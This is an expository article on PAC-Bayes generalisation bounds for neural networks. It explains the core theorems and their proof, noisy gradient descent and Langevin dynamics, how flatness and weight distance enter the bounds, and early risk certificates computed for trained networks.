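# PAC-Bayes bounds for noisy gradient descent and the robustness of minima

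## What a PAC-Bayes bound says

A PAC-Bayes bound is a guarantee about how often a trained predictor will err on new data. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the guarantee holds with high probability over the draw of the training data. "Bayes" refers to the bound's two probability distributions, which roughly correspond to the prior and posterior in Bayesian statistics. Researchers worked out the first such bounds in the late 1990s. Interest grew sharply after 2017, when the bounds first gave informative numbers for neural networks with far more parameters than training examples. For such networks, the bounds relate performance on new data to the random noise that the trained network tolerates in its parameters and to the noise present during training.

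### Training error, test error and the gap

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label. Its weights, a long list $w$ of adjustable numbers, determine which function it computes. Training adjusts $w$ to fit $n$ labelled examples, which the theory assumes are drawn independently from one unknown distribution.

The *training error* $\hat L(w)$ is the fraction of those $n$ examples that the network gets wrong. The *test error* $L(w)$ is the probability that the network gets a fresh example wrong; in practice, one estimates it on held-out data. The *generalisation gap* is $L(w) - \hat L(w)$. A network that guesses at random has no gap, so the aim is a small gap together with a small training error.

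If a network is chosen before anyone looks at the data, its gap is easy to bound. Its error on each example is like a toss of a biased coin, so Hoeffding's inequality implies that the gap exceeds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ with probability at most $\delta$. With 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about half a percentage point. This argument fails for a trained network, because training picks $w$ for its low error on these same examples. The classical solution is to bound the gap for every candidate network at once. If there are $M$ candidates, the bound rises to $\sqrt{\ln(M/\delta)/2n}$.

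For neural networks, this allowance is too large to be useful. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives the example of a small two-layer network that classifies 10,000-pixel images using 100 hidden units, with every weight either +1 or −1. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}100}$ such networks. With 10,000 training images and 95% confidence, the formula allows a gap of about 5.9 (the tutorial prints 13.58, an arithmetic slip), but an error rate cannot exceed 1. A million images would reduce the gap to 0.59, which is still higher than the 0.5 error rate of random guessing between two balanced classes. Learning theorists call such a bound *vacuous*.

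For real-valued weights, the bound uses the VC dimension instead, but the outcome is similar. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, point out that the VC dimension is typically at least the number of weights. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 72 hidden units in the first layer are enough to make the bound vacuous.

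Real networks can fit even random labels, so they are not limited to a modest set of simple functions. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR10, a benchmark with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, replaced every label with a random one, and trained standard networks with the same settings they used for the true labels. With the usual safeguards against overfitting switched off, an Inception network with 1,649,402 weights reached 100% training accuracy on both sets of labels. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, about chance, after training on the random ones. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories, without any retuning. Training on random labels took longer than training on true ones by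 only a small constant factor.

The same architecture, trained with the same optimiser, can therefore have a gap of 14 percentage points or of 90. A bound computed only from the architecture gives the same number for both runs, so that number must be at least 90 to hold for the second. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues in the other direction that if the reachable functions were simple, the random labels should have produced a high training error, which they did not. Zhang and colleagues found that weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and similar methods improved test accuracy by a few points, but most of the networks could still fit random labels with these methods switched on, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge. Any bound that separates the two runs has to depend on what training did with the particular labels.

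### The theorem

A PAC-Bayes bound has this dependence because it compares two distributions over weights. The *prior* $P$ is chosen before seeing the training data, for instance a Gaussian centred on the random weights from which training will start. The *posterior* $Q$ is chosen afterwards by any method, not necessarily Bayes' rule. For a neural network, it is often a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. A *stochastic network* draws new weights from $Q$ for every prediction. Its training error $\hat L(Q)$ and test error $L(Q)$ are the averages of $\hat L(w)$ and $L(w)$ over weights $w$ drawn from $Q$.

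The distance between the two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \Vert P) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim Q}\left[\ln \frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}\right],$$

where $Q(w)$ and $P(w)$ are the two probability densities. It is zero when $Q = P$ and positive otherwise. Suppose $Q$ is simply $P$ cut down to a region that holds a fraction $p$ of its probability. Then the divergence is $\ln(1/p)$, so a KL of 450 means that training has singled out a region with prior probability of about $10^{-195}$. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by $2\sigma^2$. The number of weights does not appear in that formula. (A $Q$ narrower than $P$ adds a further cost, and this is where the weights' tolerance of noise comes in.)

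McAllester (1999), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*, published the theorem for continuous families of predictors. In the form that McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, gives it, one fixes $P$ and a failure probability $\delta$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the $n$ training examples, every distribution $Q$ satisfies

$$L(Q) \le \hat L(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \Vert P) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \ln n + 2}{2n-1}}.$$

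The square root is the allowance for the gap. The terms in $\delta$ and $n$ add up to only about 16 for 50,000 examples at 95% confidence, so the allowance depends mainly on the ratio of the KL divergence to the number of examples.

With 95% probability over the random draw of the training set, the inequality holds for all $Q$ simultaneously. We can therefore search for $Q$ with any algorithm, stop at any time, and even choose the $Q$ that makes the right-hand side smallest. We don't need to show that the algorithm found an optimum or understand how it works.

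The prior $P$ must not depend on the data used to evaluate the bound. If one trained a two-class network until it fitted random labels and then set $P$ equal to $Q$, the KL term would vanish and the formula would allow a gap of 0.013, when the actual gap is 0.5. McAllester stresses that the guarantee does not require the prior to be true in any sense; a poor choice makes the KL term large and the bound loose, but the bound remains valid. One may also build $P$ from part of the training data and evaluate the bound on the rest.

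The theorem includes the older counting argument as a special case. If the predictors can be listed and $Q$ puts all its probability on one of them, $f$, the KL divergence is $\ln(1/P(f))$. Up to small terms, the result is what Langford, Seeger and Megiddo call the Occam's razor bound in *An Improved Predictive Accuracy Bound for Averaging Classifiers*. This doesn't work with continuous weights, because a Gaussian prior gives probability zero to any single setting of the weights, which makes the KL divergence of a single network infinite. The theorem is therefore applied to stochastic neural networks.

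A tighter version replaces the difference between the two errors with a better yardstick. For two numbers $q$ and $p$ between 0 and 1, let

$$\mathrm{kl}(q \Vert p) = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p},$$

the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $q$ and $p$. John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved in 2001 that, with the same quantifiers as before, $\mathrm{kl}(\hat L(Q) \Vert L(Q))$ is at most $(\mathrm{KL}(Q \Vert P) + \ln(n/\delta))/(n-1)$, as Dziugaite and Roy state the result. Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, trimmed this, for $n \ge 8$, to

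$$\mathrm{kl}\left(\hat L(Q) \Vert L(Q)\right) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \Vert P) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}.$$

To use the bound, one computes the right-hand side $c$ and numerically finds the largest test error $p$ with $\mathrm{kl}(\hat L(Q) \Vert p) \le c$. Since $\mathrm{kl}(q \Vert p)$ is at least $2(q-p)^2$, the gap between training and test error is at most $\sqrt{c/2}$, which is the square-root form again with slightly better constants. The improvement over the square-root form is largest when the training error is low. When $\hat L(Q)$ is zero, the bound on the test error is close to $c$, which for small $c$ is far less than $\sqrt{c/2}$.

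### A worked example

With 50,000 training examples, 95% confidence and a KL divergence of 450, the square-root form limits the gap between training and test error to $\sqrt{466/99{,}999}$, or about 0.07. If the stochastic network makes no training errors, the binary-KL form limits its test error to 0.9%. If its training error is 3%, the square-root form limits its test error to 9.8%, and the binary-KL form limits it to 5.9%.

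If the KL divergence is instead 45,000, the allowance in the square-root form is 0.67, and the binary-KL form gives a bound of 0.59 at zero training error. Both are vacuous for two balanced classes, where random guessing has an error of 0.5. For the equal-width Gaussians above, increasing the KL divergence from 450 to 45,000 corresponds to training that moves the weights a total distance of 300 prior standard deviations instead of 30.

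When a network fits random labels, the KL divergence must be large. With two classes and labels set by fair coin tosses, every network has a test error of exactly one half. If a stochastic network fits all 50,000 training labels, the left side of the binary-KL inequality equals $\ln 2$, so on all but 5% of training sets the KL divergence is at least $50{,}000 \times \ln 2 - 9$, or about 34,650. This holds for any prior fixed in advance. True labels don't force the divergence to be this large, so the bound could be small for true labels and large for random ones, even with the same network. Whether it is small on true labels for networks trained in practice is an empirical question.

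### Why the theorem holds

Seeger (2002), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalisation Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, considerably simplified the original proof using convex duality. Maurer's argument takes about half a page. For each setting $w$ of the weights, let $f(w) = n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat L(w) \Vert L(w))$, which measures how far the training error of $w$ is from its test error.

1. **Change of measure.** For any $Q$, $\mathbb{E}_{w \sim Q}[f(w)] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q \Vert P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P}[e^{f(w)}]$. This swaps an average over $Q$, which depends on the data in some complicated way, for an average over $P$, which does not. The KL divergence is the cost of the swap.
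2. **Exponential moment.** For one fixed $w$, the training error is an average of $n$ independent terms, and the mean of $e^{f(w)}$ over random training sets is at most $2\sqrt n$. Because $P$ is the same for every training set, one may exchange the two averages, and so the mean of $\mathbb{E}_{w \sim P}[e^{f(w)}]$ is also at most $2\sqrt n$. A prior that depended on the data would block the exchange.
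3. **Markov's inequality.** A non-negative random quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$. So, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $\mathbb{E}_{w \sim P}[e^{f(w)}]$ is at most $2\sqrt n/\delta$.

Substituting the third step into the first and dividing by $n$ bounds the average of $\mathrm{kl}(\hat L(w) \Vert L(w))$ over $Q$. Because kl is convex, $\mathrm{kl}(\hat L(Q) \Vert L(Q))$ is no larger than this average, and Maurer's inequality follows. The event in the third step does not depend on $Q$, so the theorem covers every $Q$ at once. Maurer identifies Markov's inequality as the loosest step. He also shows that the exponential moment is at least $\sqrt n$ for yes-or-no errors, so removing the $\ln\sqrt n$ requires a different proof.

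### Gradient descent with and without noise

Nothing so far depends on how training works. Counting errors gives a function with no useful slope, so training minimises a smooth substitute, the training loss $J(w)$. *Gradient descent* repeats the step

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla J(w_t),$$

where $\nabla J$ is the gradient and the step size $\eta$ is a small positive number. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), the workhorse of deep learning, replaces $\nabla J$ with the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples. The step is then much cheaper, and it is also noisy, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient.

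*Langevin dynamics* adds noise on purpose:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla J(w_t) + \sqrt{\frac{2\eta}{\beta}}\,\xi_t,$$

where $\xi_t$ is a fresh vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. With batch gradients in place of $\nabla J$, the method becomes *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD). The name also covers the continuous-time process that results as $\eta$ shrinks to zero. The number $\beta$ is the *inverse temperature*, a term from statistical physics, where hotter systems jitter more. A large $\beta$ means little noise, and an infinite $\beta$ gives back plain gradient descent. For a sense of scale, with $\eta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 50{,}000$ each weight receives a random kick of about 0.0006 per step, and quadrupling $\beta$ halves the kick.

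Langevin dynamics appeals to theorists because its noise has a known size and shape, whereas the noise in SGD depends on the data and the current weights. With a suitable regulariser, the process also converges in the long run to the Gibbs posterior, which has a simple formula. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil, 2026) describes Langevin methods as theoretical models of SGD and notes that people also use SGLD itself as a learning algorithm.

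### Flat and sharp minima

Training usually ends near a minimum of the loss, a point $w^*$ from which no small step leads downhill. The minimum is *flat* if the training loss rises little when the weights are perturbed, and *sharp* if it rises steeply. *Sharpness* measures this rise, and there are two common ways to compute it. The first is the average rise over random Gaussian perturbations of standard deviation $s$, which for small $s$ is roughly $\frac{s^2}{2}$ times the sum of the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$ at $w^*$. The second is the largest rise over perturbations of length at most $\rho$, which is roughly $\frac{\rho^2}{2}$ times the largest eigenvalue. The two measures can differ greatly, since a minimum may be steep in a few directions and flat in very many others.

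Three explanations of why trained networks generalise build on these tools. Some researchers credit flat minima, where a broad posterior $Q$ keeps training error low at a modest KL divergence. Others credit the noise in training, which limits how much the weights can depend on the particular training set. A third group credits simple functions, arguing that a network has little room to overfit if it has a short description or if random weights would produce it fairly often.

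## The case that flat minima generalise

The argument for flat minima is older than PAC-Bayes bounds. In the early 1990s, it concerned the number of digits needed to specify a network's weights. At a flat minimum, changing the last few digits of each weight hardly changes the training loss, so those digits can be dropped, and a network with a shorter description can memorise fewer chance patterns in its training set. The PAC-Bayes version measures description length by a KL divergence instead of digits. It also depends on the distance between the trained weights and the centre of the prior, and flatness does not guarantee generalisation unless that distance is limited.

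### Weights with few digits

Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, imagined a sender and a receiver who both have the training inputs, though only the sender has the correct outputs. The sender transmits the weights of a trained network and then the network's error on each example, which lets the receiver reconstruct every output exactly. Under the minimum description length principle, the best network is the one that makes the whole message shortest. Extra detail in the weights shortens the description of the errors but lengthens the description of the network.

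To code the weights, the two parties agree on a prior $P$ in advance. A weight rounded to a tolerance $t$ then costs $-\ln t - \ln P(w)$ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), which grows without limit as $t$ shrinks. Hinton and van Camp removed the dependence on $t$ by making the weights noisy, with what they called the "bits back" argument:

1. The sender has a distribution $Q$ over the weights, uses a string of random bits to draw one precise value from it, and transmits that value at the full price.
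2. The sender transmits the errors, so the receiver now knows all the correct outputs.
3. The receiver runs the same learning algorithm on the same data and obtains the same $Q$. Knowing both $Q$ and the value drawn from it, the receiver can work out the random bits. The message has therefore delivered an extra $-\ln t - \ln Q(w)$ nats, which count as a refund.

The tolerance cancels, and the average net code length is $\mathrm{KL}(Q \Vert P)$. This is the complexity term of McAllester's theorem, which he published six years later. If the prior for a weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight near zero that must be right to within about 0.1 takes 2.6 bits. One that must be right to within 0.001 takes 9.2 bits. Each extra decimal digit of precision adds about 3.3 bits.

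Hinton and van Camp tested the method by predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements each, using a network with 521 weights and only 105 training examples. They scaled squared test error so that always guessing the mean scores 1. The run with the lowest final cost out of five scored 0.286, compared with 0.967 for the same network without noise or penalty and 0.317 with carefully tuned weight decay. However, the shortest message came from a network that ignored its inputs and predicted roughly the mean. They called this "a serious embarrassment" and had to phase in the penalty slowly to avoid it. A short description keeps the generalisation gap small, but the error can still be high.

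In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994) placed a box around each acceptable weight vector, inside which the training error stays below a set tolerance. If the box extends $\Delta_i$ to either side of weight $i$, the description length is $-\sum_i \ln \Delta_i$, and their algorithm minimises the training error plus a multiple of this sum. Because many different boxes fit the same tolerance, they also required the permitted change in each weight to affect the outputs equally. In one experiment with 200 noisy training points, some of them wrongly labelled, the best achievable error was 9.27%. Ten networks trained in the ordinary way ended 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above it, and ten trained to find flat minima ended within 0.25 points of it.

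In PAC-Bayes terms, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's method has a uniform prior, although they considered it an advantage that the method needs no well-chosen prior. Let $P$ be uniform over a large box of half-width $R$, and $Q$ uniform over the small box with half-widths $\Delta_i$. The KL divergence is then $\sum_i \ln(R/\Delta_i)$, which equals their description length plus a constant. It depends only on flatness, not on where the small box lies within the large one. But the constant is large. With a million weights and $\Delta_i = R/10$ for each, the divergence is 2.3 million, far too large for a useful bound with any ordinary training set.

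### A Gaussian around the trained weights

For Gaussians, the KL divergence also depends on location. Let $w_0$ be the random starting weights, $w$ the trained weights, and $D$ the distance between them. Let $P$ be a Gaussian centred on $w_0$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and let $Q$ be the same Gaussian centred on $w$. The KL divergence is then $D^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so a distance of 3 gives 450 when $\sigma = 0.1$ and 45,000 when $\sigma = 0.01$. Wider noise gives a smaller KL divergence for the same distance, which is why we want weights that tolerate noise.

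The noise also raises the training loss. Write a perturbed weight vector as $w + \sigma\xi$, where $\xi$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and expand the loss $J$ to second order:

$$J(w + \sigma\xi) \approx J(w) + \sigma\, \xi^\top \nabla J(w) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\, \xi^\top H \xi,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian. The gradient term averages to zero because $\xi$ is as likely to point one way as the other. In the last term, products of different coordinates of $\xi$ average to zero and squares average to one, which leaves the sum of the diagonal entries of $H$, its trace $T$. The average rise is therefore about $\sigma^2 T/2$. Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, checked this approximation on fine-tuned networks and found it accurate to within 3%.

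Suppose that $J$ is never smaller than the number of errors it stands in for, averaged over examples. (For two classes, the logistic loss measured in bits has this property.) McAllester's bound, without its small logarithmic terms, then becomes

$$L(Q) \lesssim J(w) + \frac{\sigma^2 T}{2} + \frac{D}{2\sigma\sqrt{n}}.$$

The second term grows with $\sigma$ and the third shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma^3 = D/(2T\sqrt n)$, at which point the third term is exactly twice the second. Together they come to

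$$\frac{3}{2^{5/3}} \left(\frac{T D^2}{n}\right)^{1/3} \approx 0.95 \left(\frac{T D^2}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

For $T = 10$, $D^2 = 50$ and $n = 55{,}000$, the best $\sigma$ is about 0.115. The KL divergence is then about 1,900, the noise raises the training loss by 0.066, and the bound on the generalisation gap is 0.131, so the stochastic network's test error is at most about 0.20 above the training loss. Halving $\sigma$ raises this limit to 0.28, and doubling $\sigma$ raises it to 0.33.

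The best $\sigma$ in this calculation depends on $T$ and $D$, which come from training, but $\sigma$ is also the width of the prior, which must not depend on the training data. Dziugaite and Roy deal with this, as John Langford and Rich Caruana had done, by fixing a list of candidate widths in advance and dividing the failure probability $\delta$ among them. The bound then holds for every width on the list at once. With their list, this adds only about 11 to the KL divergence of 1,900.

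The cube root comes from the square-root form of the theorem, and other forms give other rates. Zhang, Li and Ju start from a linear PAC-Bayes bound. For a loss between 0 and 1, one case of it is

$$L(Q) \le 2\left[\hat L(Q) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \Vert P) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{n}\right].$$

The bracket multiplied by $n$ is essentially the description length that Hinton and van Camp minimised, which is the description length of the errors plus that of the weights. Balancing the same two terms now gives a multiple of $\sqrt{T D^2/n}$, which falls faster as data accumulate. However, their theorem uses a stricter notion of flatness. It replaces $T$ with the largest trace for any weights in the permitted region and any possible example, and $D$ with the radius of that region.

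A trace of 10 is also optimistically low. For a ResNet-34 (a standard image network) fine-tuned with plain SGD on six datasets, Zhang, Li and Ju measured traces from about 3,600 to 28,600. On CIFAR10, with 45,000 training images, the trace was roughly 4,100. With these values, the cube-root formula stays at 0.20 only if the weights have moved a total distance of about 0.3. Such a small distance is more plausible for fine-tuning, where the prior is centred on weights that are already good, than for training from scratch. Dziugaite and Roy avoid the approximation by minimising the bound numerically for a given network.

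### Flatness together with distance

In both formulas, flatness enters only through the product $TD^2$. A minimum with a quarter of the trace of another is no better if it lies twice as far from the prior's centre. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) made this the main point of their analysis in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*. They wrote the PAC-Bayes bound as the sum of the training error, the expected sharpness and a term containing the KL divergence, and argued that sharpness "controls only one of two relevant terms". Their simplest prior is centred at zero, so $D$ becomes the norm of the weights. Because the choice of $\sigma$ determines how the total is divided between the sharpness and KL terms, neither can be interpreted alone.

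Their experiments with true and random labels support this. They trained VGG networks, an older family of image classifiers, on subsets of CIFAR10 until the training error was zero. In part of the range they tested, a worst-case measure of sharpness gave the wrong order, with some networks trained on random labels less sharp than those trained on true labels. Neyshabur and colleagues then varied the amount of noise and plotted expected sharpness against the KL term. The curves for true labels were clearly lower. At an expected sharpness of 0.05, for example, fitting random labels required a larger norm. Additional training examples also raised the curves for random labels much more than those for true labels.

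A second experiment kept the architecture and 10,000 correctly labelled training images fixed and added a "confusion set" of randomly labelled images. All the networks fitted the 10,000 images perfectly, but test error rose with the size of the confusion set. Sharpness alone again tracked test error poorly, but at equal sharpness, networks with higher test error had larger norms. The joint measure of sharpness and norm failed in a third test. As two-layer networks trained on MNIST grew beyond 128 hidden units, their test error kept falling but the joint measure did not. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried sixteen pairings of a sharpness measure with a complexity measure and found that suitable pairs explain much of the variation in many settings, but some settings remain unexplained.

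The balance also partly answers a well-known objection, that rescaling a network's layers can change its sharpness without changing its function. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) notes that simple rescalings which reduce sharpness often increase the norm, so the combination is harder to manipulate than sharpness alone. The paper also uses the combination to apply the PAC-Bayes bound to a learned network without inspecting its weights. Suppose a learner minimises the sum of loss, sharpness and norm. If one can construct by hand a network that performs the task with a low total, the learned network's total can be no higher, so the bound applies to it. The argument assumes an idealised learner that finds the minimum.

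### Average noise and worst-case noise

The sharpness in these derivations is an average over random perturbations. The measure that Neyshabur and colleagues found wanting, which they took from Nitish Keskar and colleagues, is instead the largest rise in loss when each weight $w_i$ may move by a small multiple of $|w_i| + 1$. To see how far the two can diverge, take a million weights and a Hessian with trace 10 and largest eigenvalue 1. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.115$ moves the weights a distance of about 115, but it spreads the movement over all directions and raises the loss by only 0.066. By the same quadratic approximation, moving 115 along the steepest direction would raise the loss by about 6,600. (No real loss stays quadratic over such a distance.)

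A network can thus be sharp in the worst case and still have a good PAC-Bayes bound. Worst-case flatness is also weaker evidence of a good bound than one might expect. If the loss stays low throughout a ball of radius $\rho$ around the $d$ weights, Gaussian noise stays mostly inside the ball only when $\sigma$ is about $\rho/\sqrt d$. The KL divergence is then $dD^2/2\rho^2$, so the bound again depends on the number of weights.

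Tolerance within a box, where each weight can move by up to $\alpha$, transfers better to Gaussian noise. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) shows that all $d$ Gaussian perturbations of width $\sigma$ stay below $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2d/\delta)}$ with probability at least $1 - \delta/2$. For a million weights and $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is $5.9\sigma$. A network that tolerates every perturbation in the box therefore tolerates Gaussian noise of width $\alpha/5.9$, but the KL divergence is 35 times what a width of $\alpha$ would give. Few networks are likely to tolerate all these perturbations for a large $\alpha$, since they include moving all million weights by $\alpha$ in the most damaging combination.

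### A separate width for each weight

So far every weight has received the same amount of noise, so $\sigma$ has to be small enough for the most sensitive weights. *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) points out that a single $\sigma$ may not be the best choice. Hinton and van Camp had already given each weight its own variance, and Dziugaite and Roy do the same when they optimise the bound.

The gain is easy to calculate. Keep a prior of width $\sigma_P$ for all weights, but let weight $i$ have noise of width $\sigma_i$, and let $h_i$ be its diagonal entry in the Hessian. The average rise in loss is now $\frac12\sum_i h_i\sigma_i^2$. Narrowing $\sigma_i$ below $\sigma_P$ reduces this rise but adds to the KL divergence. For the linear bound above, the best compromise is

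$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{1 + n h_i \sigma_P^2}.$$

A weight with no curvature keeps the full width of the prior and costs nothing beyond the distance it has moved, while a steep weight gets narrow noise. Putting these widths back into the bound gives

$$L(Q) \lesssim 2J(w) + \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{D^2}{\sigma_P^2} + \sum_i \ln\left(1 + n h_i \sigma_P^2\right)\right].$$

Curvature now enters through a logarithm. Suppose that $T = 10$, $D^2 = 50$ and $n = 55{,}000$ as before, the training loss is zero, and all the curvature is in 100 weights with $h_i = 0.1$ each. The linear bound with one common width is about 0.19. With separate widths, the best $\sigma_P$ is about 0.7 and the bound is 0.016. The example is extreme because it assumes that noise of width 0.7 in all the other weights has no effect on the loss. If the same total curvature were spread thinly over millions of weights,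 the logarithm would be nearly linear and the improvement would mostly disappear. Separate widths therefore help most when a small share of the weights have most of the curvature.

Neyshabur and colleagues scale the noise to the size of each trained weight and use $\sum_i w_i^2/2\sigma_i^2$ for the KL term. That formula assumes a prior with the same widths as the noise, which would make the prior depend on the training data, so the result is a measurement rather than a guarantee. Also, when two weights can compensate for each other, the flat direction runs diagonally between them, and independent noise on each weight cannot align with it. *Dissecting Hessian* (2020) therefore aligns the axes of the Gaussian with approximate eigenvectors of each layer's Hessian and optimises the widths along those axes.

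### Bounds with gradient terms

The derivations above rely on a quadratic approximation and on Gaussian noise. Haddouche, Viallard and colleagues (2025) need neither in *A PAC-Bayesian Link Between Generalisation and Flat Minima*. They measure flatness by the size of the loss gradient, averaged over $Q$. The gradient is zero at any minimum, but a short distance away it is larger if the minimum is sharp than if it is flat.

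Their main theorem makes two assumptions about $Q$. One is a *Poincaré inequality* with constant $c$: for every smooth function $f$ with finite averages,

$$\mathrm{Var}_{w \sim Q}[f(w)] \le c\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim Q}\left[\lVert\nabla f(w)\rVert^2\right].$$

In words, a function whose gradients are small across $Q$ cannot vary much across $Q$. A Gaussian of width $\sigma$ satisfies this assumption with $c = \sigma^2$. The other assumption concerns the stochastic network's average loss on each example $z$. Over fresh examples, the mean of its square must be at most $C$ times its mean. Any loss between 0 and $C$ meets this condition, and so do some unbounded losses.

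Write $\ell(w,z)$ for the loss on one example, and let $\hat L$ and $L$ now stand for its average over the training set and over fresh data. With the free parameter in the theorem set to $1/C$, it states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all such $Q$ and all sample sizes $n$ simultaneously,

$$L(Q) \le 2\hat L(Q) + 2C\,\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \Vert P) + \ln\frac1\delta}{n} + \frac{c}{C}\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{w \sim Q}\left[\lVert\nabla_w \ell(w,z)\rVert^2\right].$$

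The proof begins with a known bound that contains the average squared loss. Haddouche and colleagues split this average into a variance over $Q$ and a squared mean. The Poincaré inequality bounds the variance by the gradient term, and the second assumption lets them absorb the squared mean into the left-hand side.

The theorem gives flat minima a bound on the test loss that shrinks like $\mathrm{KL}/n$, provided the training loss is nearly zero across $Q$ and the gradients nearly vanish there too. For a loss between 0 and 1, the linear bound already has that rate without a gradient term. The theorem therefore improves on the linear bound for unbounded losses and when $C$ is below 1, since a small $C$ reduces the weight of the KL divergence. The gradient term depends on fresh data, so one cannot compute it from the training set. A second theorem replaces it with training gradients, but requires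 the gradient to change smoothly and to satisfy its own version of the second assumption.

Haddouche and colleagues estimated $C$ while training a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images. $C$ fell from about 0.55 to 0.45, so the assumption held comfortably. But they used Gaussian noise of width 0.0001. At that width, moving the weights a distance of 3 gives a KL divergence of 450 million, which would make the bound useless. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the bound is informative.

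Flatness also limits the KL divergence for the Gibbs posterior, which is proportional to the prior times $e^{-\beta J(w)}$. If the prior satisfies a *log-Sobolev inequality*, a stronger relative of the Poincaré inequality that holds for Gaussians, then the divergence is at most a constant times $\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[\lVert\nabla J(w)\rVert^2]$. For a Gaussian prior of width $\sigma_P$, the constant is $\sigma_P^2/2$. This bound still depends on the distance $D$ between the centres of the prior and posterior, through the gradient. With a quadratic loss, the posterior is centred where the pulls of the loss and the prior balance, so the gradient there has length $D/(\beta\sigma_P^2)$. Substituting this into the formula gives back $D^2/2\sigma_P^2$.

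### The flattest solutions

Whether flatness suffices without a separate condition on distance depends on the problem. In *Flat Minima and Generalization*, Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025) show that it does not suffice in stochastic convex optimisation, a standard setting in which the loss has a single valley. They construct problems where a flat minimum of the training loss has a test loss that stays above a constant, while a sharp minimum generalises as well as any method could. Algorithms that look for flat regions can end up at the minimum that generalises poorly.

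Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, prove a positive result for two-layer networks. The inputs are Gaussian, with as many dimensions as there are training examples, and the correct output depends on only a few directions in the input. The network has at least as many hidden units as examples, so it can fit the training data perfectly in many ways, some of which generalise badly. Rescaling the two layers changes the Hessian trace without changing the function, so a low trace can't be sufficient on its own in any simple sense. Vardhan and colleagues therefore study how low the trace can go. For ReLU networks, they show that however the layers are rescaled, solutions whose hidden units point in the wrong directions have a trace at least about $\sqrt n$ times the smallest possible.

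They prove a stronger result for targets that are sums of functions, each depending on one direction of the input. If the label noise is low and the network can represent the target closely, every perfect fit whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum has a test loss that tends to zero as $n$ grows. They note that the bounds of Haddouche and colleagues do not apply in this setting, and that the construction of Schliserman and colleagues relies on special discrete inputs that Gaussian data almost never resemble. Their theorem covers only the flattest solutions, so a perfect fit with a higher trace may or may not generalise.

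## Certificates computed for trained networks

Evaluating a PAC-Bayes bound for a trained network gives an upper limit on the stochastic network's test error, often called a *risk certificate*. Over two decades, researchers went from certifying networks with two hidden units to certifying networks with 13 million weights. Much of the later improvement came from letting the prior depend on part of the training data. Researchers disagree about whether such certificates explain generalisation or only measure it.

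### Testing one weight at a time

Langford and Caruana (2001), in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, computed certificates for networks with two hidden units. Their posterior is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with a separate variance for each weight. They found the variances by experiment:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Take one weight at a time and find how much noise lowers training accuracy by a set amount (1 or 5 percentage points) while every other weight stays fixed.
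3. Noise in all the weights at once does more damage than noise in one, so rescale all the variances by a common factor until the total loss of accuracy equals the set amount.
4. Draw many noisy networks to estimate the training error of $Q$, and enter it in the binary-KL bound together with the KL divergence.

They tried this on two small problems. One was synthetic, with 100 training examples and 25 inputs, only one of which carried any information about the label. The other used 200 examples from ADULT, a set of census records. The certificates were informative on both, while the best bound then available for a fixed network was two to three orders of magnitude higher. The noise also reduced accuracy less than they had expected. On ADULT, it lowered accuracy by one percentage point on the training data and by about half a point on new data. The certificate was also a rough guide to when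 to stop training. It was lowest after about 12,000 presentations of training examples on both problems, whereas the true error was lowest after about 6,000 on the synthetic problem and 18,000 on ADULT.

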